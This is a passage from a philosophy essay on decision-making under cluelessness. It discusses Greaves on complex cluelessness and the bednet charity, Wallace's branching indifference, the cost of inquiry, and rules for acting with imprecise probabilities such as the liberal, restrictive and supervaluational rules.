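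Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails, but thinks that giving up all reasoning of this kind would go too far. Medical researchers, for example, need some assumption, before they see the evidence, about how likely a treatment is to work. The principle also seems to work in the case of the old lady, because for any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which failing to help her does.

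### Reasons on both sides

The symmetry disappears when there are particular reasons to expect a large effect in each direction. Greaves calls such cases complex cluelessness. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators have good data on how many young children's lives the nets save, and on that basis rank the charity near the top. But saving a child's life also affects population size, since the child may later have children and parents may have fewer children when more of them survive. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Greaves also raises a worry, taken from the political scientist Emily Clough, that foreign donations may make governments less inclined to provide good health care.

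The arguments that the world has too many people have no exact counterparts among the arguments that it has too few, and there is no accepted way to weigh the two sides. It would be a mistake to assign each conclusion a probability of 1/2 just because nobody has settled the matter.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes. If so, we can rely on symmetry less often than her treatment of the old lady suggests. The reasoning about dictators still seems sound, but it may be hard to find important choices whose long-run effects are all symmetric in that way.

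The agent who wants more successors probably has both kinds of ignorance. Raising her left hand might disturb the air in a way that causes extra branching, but so might raising her right hand. If branching increases with entropy, however, as one of Wallace's critics suggested, an act that burns more fuel may systematically produce more branching. An act that helps life spread may also affect how much large-scale variety the future contains. She might then have reasons for each of two acts and no way to weigh them against each other. Wallace's small-world objection is more convincing here, because she can no longer assume that later branching will multiply the number of successors from each act by the same average factor.

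Even so, such a case does not show that her preference is irrational. A donor who can't tell whether bednets do more good than harm in the long run has no reason to stop caring about people in the distant future.

### Why ignore what one cannot track?

One reason to leave something out of a decision is that the evidence about it is symmetrical. An agent who does this still treats the distant future as important, and she would change her mind if she learned that helping old ladies tends to produce dictators. She is still maximising expected value, and is able to do so, which means symmetry gives her no reason to accept the realisability requirement. It doesn't support branching indifference either, because a device designed to split the winning branch into a trillion breaks the symmetry.

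Another reason is the cost of finding out. Go back to the cook, with an even chance of fresh eggs whether or not the sixth is rotten. If she could test the first five, she would use the saucer when they were fresh and the bowl when they were stale. Her expected utility would then be

$$0.5\times28.7+0.5\times9=18.85,$$

compared with 18.7 if she simply uses the saucer. The test is worth doing only if it costs her less than 0.15. For real people, merely thinking about more possibilities has a cost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports the psychologist George Miller's finding that short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work suggests it may be as few as four.

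This justifies many small worlds, but it depends on the limits of the particular agent. A cook who could test the eggs instantly and for free should do so. As we idealise an agent by making inquiry easier, she has less excuse for ignoring things, so the difficulty of inquiry cannot support a requirement about what *idealised* agents could do. That difficulty also gives her a reason not to investigate branching, but not a reason to be indifferent to it, just as a cook who skips the test still hopes that the eggs are fresh.

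An agent may also ignore something because it cannot matter. When she bets on heads, she needs no evidence or calculation to ignore the colour of the letters that spell "heads". Even if she could learn the colour without effort, it would not change what she should do. Of the three reasons, only this one resembles branching indifference, which applies even when the agent knows that the extra branching will happen.

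A consequence may matter even if nobody can track it. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman's paper of the same name, argues that the question of what matters comes before the question of whether we can reliably track it, and that nobody can plausibly deny that invisible consequences matter in principle. A dictator in the twenty-second century would be terrible even if nobody could have traced his birth to an old lady crossing the road. If this is right, Wallace has to rely on his separate claim that there is no number of branches, and nothing like that is true of dictators or their victims.

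Lenman and Wallace both assume that a theory of what to do must guide us. Lenman concludes that we should reject consequentialism, the view that consequences alone determine what is right, while Wallace concludes that we should reject a preference. Someone who thinks that expected value gives enough guidance in the case of the old lady can resist both conclusions, at least where the evidence is symmetrical.

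### Choosing without the whole picture

An agent who rejects the requirement still has to act when her reasons conflict. Suppose the direct benefits of a donation are worth 10. Its effects on population are worth 20 if they are good and −30 if they are bad, and $q$ is the probability that they are bad. The donation is then worth

$$10+20(1-q)-30q=30-50q,$$

and keeping the money is worth 0. If the evidence supports any value of $q$ from 0.4 to 0.8, the donation may be worth anything from 10 to −10. The agent could represent her uncertainty by a whole set of probabilities, and Greaves compares three rules for an agent who does this. The table adds three other methods.

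| What the agent goes by | What she should do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate, such as $q=0.5$ | Donate, since the value is 5 | An estimate of 0.7 would be just as reasonable, and gives −5 |
| Liberal rule: an act is permissible unless some other act is better on every estimate | Either | It gives her no guidance |
| Restrictive rule: an act is permissible only if no other act is better on any estimate | Neither is permissible | She does wrong whatever she does |
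| Supervaluational rule: an act is definitely permissible, or definitely not, only if every estimate supports that verdict | It is indeterminate which act is permissible | She must act although nothing settles what she may do |
| The worst estimate for each act | Keep the money | She would also refuse an act worth between −1 and 100 |
| A rule of thumb: count only direct benefits | Donate, since the value is 10 | The effects she leaves out may be larger than those she counts |

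Greaves thinks the supervaluational rule best explains why such choices are uncomfortable. The liberal rule makes the donor seem like the ass between two bales of hay, who can pick either without worrying. One difference is that a handful of extra hay would settle the ass's choice. A gift worth 1 for keeping the money would not settle the donor's, because the donation could still be better by 9 or worse by 11.

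The liberal rule can also lead an agent to pass up a guaranteed gain, as in an example from Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). One bet loses \$10 if some claim is true and wins \$15 if it is false. A second bet wins \$15 if the claim is true and loses \$10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a \$5 gain. But an agent whose probability for the claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 may refuse the first bet, because its expected value is negative at 0.8, and then refuse the second, because its expected value is negative at 0.1. An agent with a single estimate would accept at least one of them.

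Some problems are hard to represent even with a set of probabilities. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* distinguishes uncertainty about probabilities from uncertainty about what an act would lead to in each state, and from the possibility that the agent's list of states is incomplete, so that something may happen that she never considered. Modica proposes that the agent allow for this last possibility by valuing an act somewhat less than the very good result it seems certain to bring, or somewhat more if the result is very bad. If a middling result is worth 50 and she trusts her picture of the problem to a degree of 0.9, an act that seems certain to bring 90 is worth 50 + 0.9 × 40 = 86, and one that seems certain to bring 10 is worth 14. The method is easy to follow, but the agent has to decide how far to trust her own picture, and what she has overlooked may be much worse than anything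 in it.

Rules of thumb are easier still, and one can sometimes test them without tracing every consequence. A doctor can learn from past patients that a treatment usually helps, without knowing what each of them went on to do. But this evidence covers only effects that somebody has measured. The donor could not use it to estimate how a donation would affect the population of the next century, nor could an agent use it to find out which of her acts had produced more branches.

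People still make choices with conflicting reasons all the time. Greaves mentions choosing a degree, taking a job, having children and giving up caffeine. Each has good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people manage to decide, and she thinks that being paralysed by every such choice would be closer to an illness than to good reasoning. She suggests that donors who feel paralysed may be making the same mistake, or that their discomfort has some other source that she has not identified.
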